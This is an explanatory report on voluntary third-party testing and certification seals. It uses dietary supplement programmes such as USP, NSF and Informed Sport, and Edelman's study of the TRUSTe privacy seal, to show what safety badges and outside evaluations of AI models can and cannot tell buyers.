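# Voluntary third-party testing as a trust signal: what dietary supplements teach about certifying AI models

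## What third-party testing is and why sellers use it

Third-party testing is testing by an organization that neither sells nor buys the product. In the United States, companies may sell dietary supplements (vitamins, minerals, herbs, amino acids and similar products) without government approval. Some of these companies pay outside organizations to test their products and license them a seal. Similarly, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly invite outside evaluators to examine their models, obtain certificates for how they manage risk, and mention both to customers. Sellers in both markets mostly do this by choice, hoping that a good result will help sales.

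### Qualities that a buyer cannot check

A shopper buying turmeric capsules can compare prices, read the label, and learn within a week whether the capsules are easy to swallow. But taking them won't show whether they contain the stated dose, traces of lead, or a drug that the label omits. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency responsible for supplements, does not test them before sale. According to the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Dietary Supplements*, a consumer who wants an analysis may contact the manufacturer or a commercial laboratory, which takes a lot of effort for one bottle.

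A company that wants an AI model for its customer-service desk is somewhat better off than a supplement buyer. An AI model is a trained neural network, and an AI system is the product built around it, including its instructions, tools and safeguards. The company can try the system on a few hundred of its own customers' questions and count the good answers. It will learn much less this way about how the system behaves when a skilled attacker works on it for a month, or whether the model has dangerous abilities that ordinary questions never bring out. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the company cannot inspect its internals, and probably would not know what to look for if it could.

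Economists use the term "credence quality" for a quality that buyers cannot judge even after using the product. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the term to Phillip Nelson's earlier classification, which separated qualities buyers can judge before purchase from experience qualities, which they can judge only through use. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, illustrate Nelson's two categories with clothes, which a buyer can inspect in the shop, and wine, which a buyer has to drink. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) describe credence goods as those where the seller knows more than the buyer before the sale and often still does afterward. Vitamins are a common example, used in *Learning in Credence Good Markets*. Most products have more than one kind of quality. Buyers can judge a protein powder's taste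 by trying it, but not its lead content. Similarly, they can easily judge a chatbot's fluency, but not its resistance to attack.

Repeat custom does not discipline sellers on credence qualities such as purity, because customers never notice the difference. For the same reason, a maker who spends money on purity cannot easily charge for it. An outside check may help, but only under two conditions that Holland (2016), writing about organic food, reports from earlier theory: the outside body must be able to monitor the producer more cheaply than a consumer could, and its monitoring must be accurate often enough.

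### Whose check it is

*Conformity assessment* (2020), published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, classifies checks by the interest of whoever performs them. A first-party check is done by the provider, which includes the product's owners, investors and promoters. A second-party check is done by someone with a user's interest in the product. A third-party check is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

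A supplement maker performs a first-party check when its own chemists measure the vitamin C in its tablets. A pharmacy chain performs a second-party check when it analyses a supplier's tablets before stocking them, and a laboratory with no stake in either company performs a third-party check. In AI, a developer's staff perform a first-party check when they try to get weapons instructions out of their own model. A bank performs a second-party check when it tries to make a chatbot fail before signing the contract, and an evaluation firm that belongs to neither company performs a third-party check.

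ISO/IEC count a check as first-party, even when an external body performs it, if that body acts on the provider's behalf and under its control. A laboratory is therefore at best a doubtful third party if it tests only the capsules a maker selects, by the method the maker prescribes, for a report the maker may withhold. The same is true of contractors who attack an AI model by following the developer's script. The standard also distinguishes independence, which is freedom from another's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. A laboratory that the seller doesn't control may still depend on the seller's fees, which can threaten its impartiality.

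The ISO/IEC standard classes consumer organisations and consumer-protection regulators as second parties because they represent users. Most people, though, would call a consumer magazine's laboratory a third party, and also a government institute that tests AI models. This looser sense, any tester who is neither the seller nor the buyer, is good enough for most purposes, since buyers worry about the tester's tie to the seller.

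### From a measurement to a certificate

The words "tested", "inspected", "audited", "certified" and "accredited" name different activities, and a buyer can infer different things from each, but advertisers use them almost interchangeably. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Activity | What it establishes | Supplement example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | One or more characteristics of a thing, by a set procedure | A laboratory measures the lead in a sample of protein powder | An evaluator puts 500 hacking problems to a model and counts the solutions |
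| Inspection | Whether a thing meets requirements, often by professional judgement | An inspector opens cartons from one production lot and checks tamper seals and labels | A security specialist examines a chatbot's settings before launch |
| Audit | How far records and practices meet requirements fixed in advance | An auditor reads a factory's batch records | An auditor compares a developer's risk records with a management standard |
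| Certification | An outside body's formal statement that a product, process or organisation meets a standard | A certifier approves a magnesium tablet and licenses its seal | A certifier approves the way a developer manages AI risk |
| Accreditation | A higher body's formal statement that a laboratory or certifier is competent | An accreditation body assesses the laboratory that measured the lead | An accreditation body assesses the firm that certified the developer |

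*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, points out that testing does not include attestation, which is a statement that the product fulfils a requirement. Someone still has to compare the test result with the requirement, decide whether the product meets it, and issue that statement under their name. Supplement companies often show customers a certificate of analysis, which is a laboratory's report of the results for one sample or production lot. Despite its name, it is a test report and does not certify anything in the formal sense.

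An AI evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do or refuses to do, has the same limit. If a model solves 40% of a set of hacking problems, it has neither passed nor failed until someone decides what score is too high. Developers usually report such results in a system card, a document about a model's tests and risks that they publish when they release it. The developer writes the card, though it may well describe third-party testing. If the developer concludes in the card that the model is safe enough to release, ISO/IEC call that conclusion a declaration, the first-party counterpart of certification. Under ISO/IEC's definitions, "self-certification" is a contradiction in terms, but the phrase is common in AI. *AI Certification*, a review of programmes and proposals in the field, found self-certification among the main forms on offer.

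The activities also differ in what they cover. Carnahan and Phelps note that an inspection generally shows only that the inspected items, or the lot they came from, meet the requirements. To vouch for continuing production, many certifiers of mass-produced goods add surveillance, which means repeating some of the checks at intervals on samples from the factory or from shops, but some programmes omit it. A management-system certificate covers how an organisation runs its affairs, so a developer that holds one has shown something about its procedures but nothing directly about its model's answers. A standard can also leave out an important part of a product. Carnahan and Phelps describe a coffee pot whose cord meets an electrical safety standard that does not cover the heating element.

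"Accreditation" can mean assessing products against criteria or assessing the bodies that do the assessing. PUBLIC's *Ofcom Tech Accreditation Landscape* (2023), a study for the British communications regulator, uses the word in both senses. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, "accredited" technology meets minimum standards of accuracy in detecting certain illegal content, which is closer to what the international vocabulary calls certification. The study also describes Singapore's AI Verify, in which a company assesses its own AI system with a tool that government agencies developed. A buyer who reads that an AI product is accredited would need to ask whether anyone assessed the product itself or only the body that assesses such products.

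### Certification marks and home-made seals

The round emblem on a bottle may belong to an outside certifier, or it may be the seller's own design. US trademark law treats the two differently. A trademark identifies the source of goods. The U.S. Code defines a certification mark as a word, name, symbol or device that someone other than its owner uses to certify the origin, material, quality, accuracy or another characteristic of that person's goods or services. The Patent and Trademark Office's guide *Certification mark applications* gives the example of a dishwasher with two logos. The LG logo identifies the brand, and the Energy Star logo shows that the machine met an efficiency standard from the Environmental Protection Agency, which does not make or sell dishwashers.

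To register a mark already in use, the certifier must declare that it does not produce or market the goods in question and that it controls how others use the mark. It must also file a copy of its standards. These duties continue after registration. Under the U.S. Code's *Cancellation of registration*, a person whom the registration harms may petition at any time to cancel it on any of four grounds:

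- the owner does not control the use of the mark;
- the owner produces or markets goods that carry it;
- the owner lets people use it for purposes other than certifying;
- the owner discriminates by refusing a seller who does meet the standard.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, may apply for cancellation on the same grounds.

A supplement company that prints a gold "lab tested" shield on its own bottles is outside this system, as is an AI company that puts a "trusted AI" badge on its website. Because each company sells the goods itself, it could not keep a certification mark for them. At most it has an ordinary trademark. It doesn't have to file a standard or let competitors use the emblem, however good their products are. The words are still an advertising claim and must be truthful, like any other words on the label.

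Still, Fromer (2017) argues in *The Unregulated Certification Mark(et)* that the law lets certifiers keep their standards vague and redefine them without oversight. Buyers may also misread an honest mark. In Fromer's example, they might take the Good Housekeeping seal to mean that a product is generally worth buying, when it means that the product performs as intended. A buyer can infer from a registered certification mark that someone other than the seller owns the standard and has filed a copy of it, but not how demanding the standard is.

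AI developers often signal testing to buyers without using a mark. They may just name a respected evaluator in a system card or sales presentation. In this report, a "safety badge" is any seal, label, certificate or named evaluator that a seller uses to tell buyers that someone checked an AI product.

### What the law leaves to the seller

Much of the appeal of supplement seals comes from the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994. Under the Act, the FDA has no authority to approve supplements before they go on sale, and a company generally need not show the agency its evidence of safety before or after. The main exception is that, for many ingredients not marketed in the United States before 15 October 1994, the company must send the FDA its safety information at least 75 days before sale. Otherwise a company can often launch a supplement without notifying the agency (FDA, 2022),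 so the FDA has no complete list of the supplements on the market. It can inspect factories and act against unsafe products, but mostly after people have begun to take them.

The Act also allowed the FDA to write rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the legal requirements for how a factory makes and checks its products. The FDA took thirteen years to do so. FDA's *Backgrounder on the Final Rule for Current Good Manufacturing Practices* (2007) says the final rule aims to ensure that a supplement contains what its label lists and no harmful contaminants. The agency acted partly because it had found undeclared ingredients of prescription drugs for erectile dysfunction in some products. An undeclared or forbidden substance like these is called an adulterant.

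The GMP rule makes the maker responsible for testing. Under *Requirement to Establish a Production and Process Control System*, in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), the maker sets its own specifications for identity, purity, strength and composition, along with limits on contamination. It must verify the identity of every dietary ingredient with at least one test or examination, unless the FDA grants an exemption. For an ingredient's other specifications, it may rely on the supplier's certificate of analysis if it has confirmed the supplier's results and periodically re-confirms them. It must then check the finished product, but may test only a statistical sample of batches for selected specifications. The methods must be scientifically valid, and may be chemical or based on the material's look, smell and taste.

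All of this is first-party activity, except for the supplier's certificates, which come from another seller. A company can fully comply with the rule without an outside laboratory testing any of its pills. The rule also does not address whether the supplement benefits the customer.

Outside testing of AI models has even less basis in law and depends largely on contracts. Legislators have begun to regulate parts of the field, but in most cases the developer and the evaluator agree on which version of the model the evaluator can access, for how long, whether the safeguards are on, and what the evaluator may publish afterwards.

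### Why a seller would pay for a check

*Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), by the British government body CDEI, observes that regulation creates the need for certification in aerospace, nuclear safety and medical devices. Where regulation does not require it, CDEI found, companies seek certificates to stand out from competitors and build a recognisable brand. Carnahan and Phelps add a more defensive motive, which is that an outside result helps a company substantiate its claims in advertising and on labels.

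According to Carnahan and Phelps, buyers and regulators generally accept a supplier's own declaration when a faulty product would do little harm, when suitable penalties exist, or when someone can pull the product from the market. A buyer who doubts all three conditions has reason to want an outside assessment, and a seller who can supply one has an advantage. Fromer notes that sales of certified goods can depend on the certification, and that major certifiers are themselves businesses that collect many millions of dollars a year in fees.

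A good maker may want a mark because it has no other way to prove what it has done, while a mediocre one may want it because it is cheap and customers will not check what it stands for. Both then put the same mark on the bottle. According to *AI Certification*, this can happen when companies display the symbol without putting its substance into practice, or when the programme fails to achieve its stated goals.

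Information can get lost at several steps between a test and a buyer's decision. An outside body has to set a standard, examine the product against it and award a mark or, as often happens in AI, only report the results. The supplement or model it tests has to match the one customers use. The tester also needs auditor independence, the freedom to find against the seller without losing pay, access or the right to publish. The seller then turns the finding into an advertising claim, which the buyer may not understand as the tester meant it. Each seller also decides whether to take part, and if the mark is easy to get, worse sellers may seek it more eagerly than better ones, which economists call adverse selection. Finally, someone has to detect false products and seals, and make sure that sellers lose more from them than they gained.

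## When a seal tells a buyer something

If every bottle on a pharmacy shelf carried the same seal, a shopper could not use it to choose between them. A seal helps only if the products that carry it are better, on average, than the ones that don't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the exact condition.

### Good sellers must hold it more often

In a hypothetical market of 1,000 AI models, 700 are sound and 300 are unsound, where "sound" stands for whatever quality the buyer cares about but cannot check, such as resistance to attack. A safety badge appears on 80% of the sound models and 40% of the unsound ones. That makes 560 sound models and 120 unsound ones with a badge, so a badged model is sound with probability 560/680, or 82%. Among the models without a badge, 140 are sound and 180 are not, so the probability is 140/320, or 44%. If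 the buyer ignores badges, it is 70%.

In symbols, let P(t) be the buyer's initial probability that a product is trustworthy, and let s stand for the presence of a seal. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a product with a seal is trustworthy:

P(t | s) = P(s | t) P(t) / [P(s | t) P(t) + P(s | not t) P(not t)]

The seal raises the buyer's confidence if P(t | s) is greater than P(t), which requires P(s | t) to be greater than the expression in square brackets. That expression is a weighted average of P(s | t) and P(s | not t). A number exceeds its average with another number only when it is the larger of the two, so the condition comes down to this:

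P(s | t) > P(s | not t)

A seal is evidence that a seller is trustworthy only if trustworthy sellers hold it more often than untrustworthy ones. Edelman (2009) derives this condition in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* and tests it on real seals.

Suppose the developers of unsound models learn how to get the badge, and 80% of their models now carry it too. A badged model is then sound with probability 560/800, or 70%, the same as for the market as a whole, so the badge gives buyers no information about soundness. If 90% of unsound models carry it, a badged model is sound with probability 67% and an unbadged one with probability 82%, so buyers would do better to choose a model without the badge.

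Whether a badge is informative doesn't depend on the share of sound models in the market, but that share still matters to the buyer. If only 20% of models were sound, the original badge would be just as informative, but only a third of the models carrying it would be sound.

A competent test does not guarantee that a badge is informative, because sellers choose whether to apply. Suppose 90% of sound models and 50% of unsound ones would pass a test, but developers submit only 50% of the sound models and 90% of the unsound ones. Then 45% of each group gets the badge, so it doesn't help buyers tell the two groups apart. This is adverse selection, a term from insurance, where the people who most expect to make a claim are the keenest to buy a policy.

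An informative seal also harms sellers who lack it. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim find that certification can make the market for uncertified goods collapse. In the first example, a buyer who insists on at least even odds that a model is sound would reject every unbadged model, including 140 sound ones.

### The TRUSTe privacy seal

Testing whether a real seal meets the condition requires measuring the quality that buyers can't see, in products with and without the seal. Edelman did this for websites. In the early 2000s, the best-known online seal belonged to TRUSTe, which certified sites' privacy practices. According to Edelman, the companies that founded TRUSTe were trustworthy and preferred private certification to the privacy regulation the FTC was threatening. The FTC endorsed such seals in 1999 but later brought a case against TRUSTe.

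At first TRUSTe required only that a site have a privacy policy. Later it also required sites to disclose how they collected and used information, but it relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. Some of its rules repeated obligations sites already had, such as the legal duty to let people unsubscribe from email. Edelman reports that TRUSTe revoked two certifications in ten years, and that none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 led it to require a change from a member.

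Edelman measured site quality with data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated systems visited websites and checked them for problems. One system entered a new email address in every form it found and counted the messages that arrived. Another installed each program a site offered on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Others looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites. Edelman disclosed in the paper that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

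The study covered about half a million of the sites that were most visited according to a large US internet provider. Edelman compared SiteAdvisor's ratings with the member lists of TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, a rival privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau.

| Seal | Certified, trustworthy | Certified, untrustworthy | Uncertified, trustworthy | Uncertified, untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 874 | 50 | 515,309 | 13,148 |
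| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 515,898 | 13,196 |

Of the sites with TRUSTe's seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the sites without it. Untrustworthy sites were more likely to hold the seal than trustworthy ones (0.38% against 0.17%), the reverse of what the Bayes condition requires. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less after seeing the seal.

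The gap could have an innocent explanation. Companies that seek a privacy seal tend to run complex sites, which can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways than a simple page can. Edelman ran regressions that controlled for a site's traffic and whether its address ended in .com or .org, and the seal was still associated with lower trustworthiness. Among sites that offered downloads or had sign-up forms, the estimated effect was about half as large but still statistically significant, so the type of site probably explains part of the gap. This narrower comparison is also more useful to visitors, who can usually see that a site is a complex commercial one and want to know whether the seal sets it apart from similar sites.

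The membership also seems to have got worse. Edelman recovered old member lists from the Internet Archive and found no untrustworthy sites among 28 members in January 1998. The share was 1.8% of 1,467 members two years later and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. The 2006 figure is lower than 5.4%, apparently because it covers all members and not just those among the most visited sites. This evidence is weaker because Edelman could not observe how sites had behaved in the past, and assumed that any site untrustworthy at the time of the study had always been so. Finding no untrustworthy sites in 1998 could also be luck, since there were only 28 members.

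### TRUSTe's reply

TRUSTe (2006) responded to an early draft of the study in September 2006. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. It also said it monitored members through complaints and with tools such as "email seeding". The draft had named four sites as examples of bad practice by certified sites. According to TRUSTe, two had since left the programme, a third had never held the seal and appeared on the public list because of a database error, and the fourth would have to submit its software to a new certification scheme.

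The corrections hardly change the numbers. Removing all four sites from the table would leave 46 untrustworthy sites among 920 certified ones, or 5.0%, still twice the rate for uncertified sites. The 12% rejection rate is weak evidence that certified sites are more trustworthy, because a certifier can reject that share of applicants and still have a worse membership than the web as a whole if enough bad sites apply and pass.

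TRUSTe had a better point about what SiteAdvisor measured. TRUSTe certified privacy practices, and its rules did not restrict how much email a site sent or what software it offered, so a site could follow its privacy policy fully and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman answers that users don't know these distinctions and treat a seal as a sign of good business practice in general. Both can be right. The study is good evidence that the seal was no guide to the things SiteAdvisor checked, which most visitors would care about, though it is not strong evidence that TRUSTe's members broke TRUSTe's rules.

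TRUSTe also said that, as an accreditation programme, it would err towards rating companies trustworthy, whereas SiteAdvisor had sometimes erred the other way. A lenient certifier gives its seal to more good sites and more bad ones, and the Bayes condition depends on both rates.

### A stricter rival

BBBOnLine had stricter requirements. An applicant had to belong to the Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and meet about three dozen rules on its privacy policy and practices. Only 1.0% of the sites BBBOnLine certified were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites it had not certified.

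BBBOnLine's better result rests on three bad sites out of 287, where the rate for uncertified sites would predict about seven. If the seal were uninformative, three or fewer would still turn up about 7% of the time, and Edelman's regressions do not find a statistically significant difference. Among complex sites, the printed estimate is negative, though also not significant, yet the text says the favourable result holds there too. BBBOnLine's strictness may well have kept bad sites out, but the numbers are too small to show it.

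Strict checking was also slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates and had a backlog of applicants. It closed the privacy programme to new applicants after Edelman had drafted the paper. The Better Business Bureau also had a reliability seal with some fifty thousand members, which it examined less closely. Edelman found these members somewhat less trustworthy than those with the privacy seal.

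### How a worthless seal survives

If buyers knew that a seal meant nothing, they would ignore it, sellers would stop paying for it, and the programme would close. Edelman suggests two explanations for why TRUSTe did not close, both of which require only some buyers to be mistaken.

Some users may learn slowly and judge a seal by the sites that held it in earlier years. If so, a certifier that starts with reputable members earns a good reputation, and less reputable sites that join later can benefit from it until users notice the change. Membership should then worsen over time, as TRUSTe's did. Edelman (2006) wrote in a blog post that a dubious site can show the same seal that users have already seen on dozens of legitimate sites. Microsoft and eBay both displayed TRUSTe's seal.

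Other users may never learn. A bad site then profits from the seal as long as the extra sales to these users exceed the fee, which for TRUSTe was at most $7,999 a year. Sellers can easily measure these extra sales by showing the seal to some visitors and hiding it from others. TRUSTe advertised that one client, Realty Tracker, reported more registrations after displaying the seal. Hundreds of firms renewed every year, which suggests that the seal brought in business. This isn't evidence that the seal was accurate, because a seller's experiment measures only whether visitors believe it. TRUSTe also had little short-run reason to tighten its rules, since the firms it certified paid its fees.

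Supplements and AI models seem more exposed to this problem than many websites, because their buyers get fewer clues. A website visitor who signs up for a free gift and then receives 400 junk emails a week has a chance of working out who is responsible.

### When buyers know only the average

The economic theory of seals starts with a market without them. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows how hidden quality can stop all trade in a market for used cars. Owners know how good their cars are, while buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale at each price. In the model, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to be sold.

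At any price p, however, only owners whose cars have a quality below p will sell. Those cars have an average quality of p/2, which is worth three quarters of p to a buyer, so nobody will pay p. If the price is 1, the cars on offer are worth 0.75 to buyers. If it drops to 0.75, the better cars leave the market and the rest are worth about 0.56. The same happens at every price, so no cars are sold. Akerlof therefore counts the honest business that dishonesty drives out as part of its cost, along with the losses of people who are cheated.

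Akerlof's model assumes that buyers and sellers care only about average quality and that sellers cannot prove the quality of what they sell. Real markets usually work better than this implies, and supplements sell in large numbers. Akerlof lists institutions that help, including guarantees, brand names and licensing. A brand name works partly because disappointed customers can stop buying. That helps little with credence qualities, which buyers cannot judge even after using the product.

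### Why silence is not always bad news

A seller with a good product has a reason to prove it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, argues that this should be enough to reveal the quality of every product, even if there is only one seller. Grossman's example is a box that holds up to 100 apples. If the seller states that it contains at least six, buyers can conclude that it contains exactly six, because with seven the seller would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, buyers assume that the box is empty. Any seller with apples in the box therefore does best to state the exact number.

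Economists call this unravelling. With many sellers, the best one discloses first, which gives the second best a reason to stand out from those who remain, and so on down to the worst. If the market for AI models worked this way, every sound model would carry a badge, and a buyer could treat a model without one as unsound.

Grossman assumes that disclosure costs nothing, that anyone can verify a claim after the sale, that sellers do not lie, and that buyers are rational and know that the seller is informed. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data, who may hide some but cannot misreport any. Milgrom points out that the buyer must be able to detect that the salesman is withholding something. In a second version, the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A developer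 that runs forty safety evaluations and puts the best ten in a sales presentation is in much the same position.

Outside these models, many sellers stay silent and do well. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews the reasons. If disclosure is expensive, only sellers above some level of quality will pay for it. A small supplement maker with a clean factory may find a seal too expensive, so the products without one include good ones. Buyers may also be unaware that a rating exists, fail to understand it, or make naive guesses about the sellers who don't show theirs. Restaurants, for example, usually didn't show their hygiene reports until regulators made them. Sometimes a whole industry prefers silence. Even a cigarette maker with a less harmful product had little to gain from publicising the long-term harm of smoking.

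Sellers may also lack the information themselves. Dranove and Jin describe theoretical work in which a duty to disclose all findings leads sellers to investigate less, as when a drug company limits its studies of side effects. This seems especially relevant to AI because a developer may not know whether a model has a dangerous ability until someone tests for it.

Experimental evidence suggests that buyers are part of the problem. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had some participants decide whether to reveal private information to others, who then had to act on what they knew. The informed participants disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and on average they predicted the others' reactions accurately. Many recipients were not sceptical enough about silence, at least without repeated feedback. Supplement buyers get almost no feedback on purity, so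 there is little reason to expect them to do better.

### How much a certifier chooses to reveal

The discussion so far has assumed that a certifier simply reports what it finds, but a certifier is often a business and can decide how much to publish. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, shows that in some markets a monopoly certifier earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

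An invented example shows why. Suppose products' values to buyers are spread evenly from $0 to $100, and unsold products are worth nothing to their sellers. Testing costs the certifier nothing, and buyers assume that an uncertified product is worthless. If the certifier publishes each product's exact value and charges everyone the same fee, it earns the most by charging $50. Only sellers whose products are worth at least $50 will pay, so it earns an average of $25 per seller in the market. Now suppose it announces only that a seller took part. If every seller takes part, certified products sell for their average value of $50, so even the seller of the worst product will pay almost $50 for the seal. The certifier nearly doubles its income, but buyers learn nothing from the seal because every product carries it.

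The result depends on several assumptions. In Quesada and Peyrache's *Monopoly intermediary and information transmission*, which extends Lizzeri's model, the seller has no other way to signal quality, and the certifier can discover the true quality and commit in advance to what it will disclose. The fee structure also matters. Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *The irrelevance of fee structures for certification*, show that a flat fee leads a profit-maximising certifier to issue vague certificates, because weak sellers won't pay the full fee for a report that exposes them. If the fee can vary with the certificate awarded, the certifier can reveal everything and earn the same profit. Regulators of credit rating agencies have worried that such fees encourage inflated ratings, a danger this model leaves out.

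Other models give slightly more hopeful results. Lizzeri finds that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001), sellers choose the quality of their products. A certifier leads them to choose higher quality than they otherwise would, but still lower than if buyers could see the quality for themselves. In *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024), the most profitable scheme leaves some sellers without information about their own product, so buyers cannot tell whether a seller who discloses nothing has bad information or no information.

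Coarse seals are common. *Coarse Grades* contrasts the voluntary Energy Star label, a simple pass, with the mandatory EnergyGuide label, which gives an appliance's exact energy use. Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical goods, typically keeps the exact results confidential. A coarse seal can meet the Bayes condition if its standard is high enough to keep many bad products out. TRUSTe's standard was low, even though it had a stricter competitor. Edelman notes that Lizzeri's theory would predict a low standard.

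## How a supplement earns a seal

Most supplement seals convey little detail. The United States Pharmacopeia (USP), which sets quality standards for medicines, runs one of the stricter programmes. According to USP's *FAQs*, it gives its test results to the manufacturer and does not publish them. So what a shopper can infer from the mark depends on the requirements the product had to meet.

### From application to retest

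A company seeks the USP Verified Mark for individual products, not for its whole brand, so a mark on its magnesium tablets is not direct evidence about its fish oil. In Vitamin Retailer's interview *Edward Wyszumiala, Director of Market Development, United States Pharmacopeia (USP)*, Wyszumiala says that some brands carry the mark on only some of their products, or only at certain retailers. Because verification takes time, makers sometimes wait to see whether a new product sells before seeking the mark.

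USP first reviews the company's quality system, meaning how it controls and checks production. If the essential parts are in place, auditors visit the factory and follow the process from the arrival of raw materials to the shipping of finished bottles. They compare what they find with the FDA's GMP rule, its rules on preventing hazards in food, and USP's own chapter on supplement manufacturing. USP staff then read the production and quality records for specific lots. They might look for proof that someone confirmed the identity of the magnesium before it went into the mixer.

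A certifier also has to examine the formula and the label. NSF, formerly the National Sanitation Foundation, certifies supplements against NSF/ANSI 173, the American national standard for their ingredients. NSF's *Supplement and Vitamin Certification* describes three reviews. One compares the label with the contents, another assesses the safety of the ingredients the maker adds on purpose, and the last looks for contaminants and undeclared ingredients.

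USP staff then test samples of the magnesium tablets in a laboratory. They check whether the tablets contain the stated dose and break up properly so the body can absorb the magnesium. They also check that heavy metals, pesticides, dioxins, microbes and some other contaminants are below set limits. Some limits apply to only one ingredient. Contemporary Clinic's *Dietary Supplement Quality* gives the example of ginkgo, for which USP limits ginkgolic acids, potentially dangerous compounds in the plant.

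If testing finds a problem, USP works with the manufacturer to resolve it. The mark therefore shows that the product eventually met the requirements, but not whether it did so on the first attempt.

A company that passes may print the mark, under contract, on its labels, packaging and advertisements. When USP launched the programme, Drug Topics reported that manufacturers would have to sign a licensing agreement and that USP would not disclose its fees.

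Every year after that, USP audits the factory again, reviews records and tests bottles taken from shop shelves. According to NSF's *How to Get Certified*, its yearly checks also cover customer complaints and any change of formula or supplier, with further tests if a change justifies them. Without that review, a company could change its recipe after certification and keep the mark. NSF can also withdraw a certification, and the company must then stop using the mark.

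### Six programmes compared

Other programmes require only some of these steps, but NSF Certified for Sport, a programme for athletes, requires them all and adds another. A product must come from a factory with a GMP certificate and pass the contents certification, and then NSF tests production lots for 290 substances that sports organisations ban. NSF adds newly banned substances to the list, and gave the number as more than 295 in a 2026 press release.

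Informed Sport, run by the testing company LGC, also serves athletes. Informed Sport's *The Benefits* says that the program tests every batch before sale. The maker sends in two sealed samples, and LGC tests one and stores the other for the product's shelf life. LGC also buys up to four samples a year without warning the maker, partly to check that the batches on sale are the ones it received.

ConsumerLab, which publishes supplement reviews, tests products for a fee under its *Quality Certification Program* but does not accept samples directly from manufacturers. The Clean Label Project concentrates on contaminants. According to its *Purity Award*, it buys products from shops and brand websites and sends them to an accredited laboratory.

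NatMed Pro's *Quality Certifications*, a comparison by the editors of a reference service on natural medicines, fills some gaps in the certifiers' own descriptions.

| Programme | Who picks the sample | How often | What the tests cover | Factory audit | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USP Verified | USP staff; later from shops | Yearly | Label contents, contaminants, disintegration | On site, yearly | Verified products, but no test results |
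| NSF contents certification | NSF, from shops, according to NatMed Pro | Yearly | Label contents, contaminants | On site, yearly | Certified products; notices of misused marks |
| NSF Certified for Sport | As above for contents; not stated for lot tests | Contents yearly; drug tests by production lot | The above, plus about 290 banned substances | On site, once or twice a year | Tested lots; notices of misused marks |
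| Informed Sport | The maker; LGC for up to four surprise tests a year | Every batch | More than 300 drugs and related compounds | Site evaluation, which NatMed Pro describes as a single review of documents | Certified products |
| ConsumerLab's certification programme | ConsumerLab | Yearly | Label contents, contaminants, disintegration | None | Products that pass; the maker owns the results |
| Clean Label Project | Clean Label Project, from shops and websites | Yearly | Heavy metals, pesticides, plasticisers and others | Not stated | Not stated |

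None of the descriptions gives a price, and ConsumerLab says only that its fee is lower for products in a category it is about to review. Failures are also hard to find. A product that fails ConsumerLab's certification doesn't appear on the list of passes, so a shopper can't tell it from a product whose maker never applied.

Experts disagree about which seals are good, mostly because they want to know different things. NatMed Pro rates Informed Sport "insufficient" because the programme doesn't confirm that a product's contents match its label. The US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA), which tests American athletes for drugs, recommends the same programme in its *REDUCE your Risk of Testing Positive or Experiencing Adverse Health Effects*. Both judgements are reasonable. A sprinter can accept a protein powder with 10% less protein than the label claims, but not one with a trace of a steroid. Someone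 who takes iron for anaemia cares more about getting the labelled dose than about such traces.

USP's programme has the opposite gap. NatMed Pro gives it the top rating, "comprehensive", but reports that it does not test for drugs or banned ingredients, so athletes can't rely on the USP mark to avoid them. The names of programmes are also easy to confuse. Informed Sport tests every batch, while its sister programme, Informed Choice, tests products from the shelf once a month. USADA warns athletes to choose Informed Sport.

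Some of the certifiers' claims about themselves deserve a little scepticism. NSF calls itself the only independent organisation that offers "true testing" of supplements, although USP and ConsumerLab also have products tested. NSF also says its contaminant review ensures that a product has no undeclared ingredients, but according to NatMed Pro, only the sport programme checks for drugs. No laboratory can search for every possible substance, so a buyer worried about hidden drugs seems safer relying on NatMed Pro's narrower account.

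Seals also differ in whether their standard is fixed or relative. The Clean Label Project's ordinary certificate uses limits drawn from Californian, federal and European rules and from the organisation's own data. Its Purity Award instead goes to products that rank in the top third of their category. If most protein powders contained a lot of lead, the best third would still qualify. In a very clean category, a product could miss the award because of differences too small to affect anyone's health.

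### Two weaker signals

A company that doesn't want to put its products through any of this can still show customers a GMP certificate, which means that an auditor found that the factory met good manufacturing practice standards. NSF's version covers the FDA's GMP rule and some additional requirements, and a factory that fails must go through a new audit. But the certification involves no product testing, as Nutritional Outlook's *Understanding and Using NSF Certifications* points out, so NSF forbids these companies to put its mark on product labels or to state there that an NSF-registered factory made the product.

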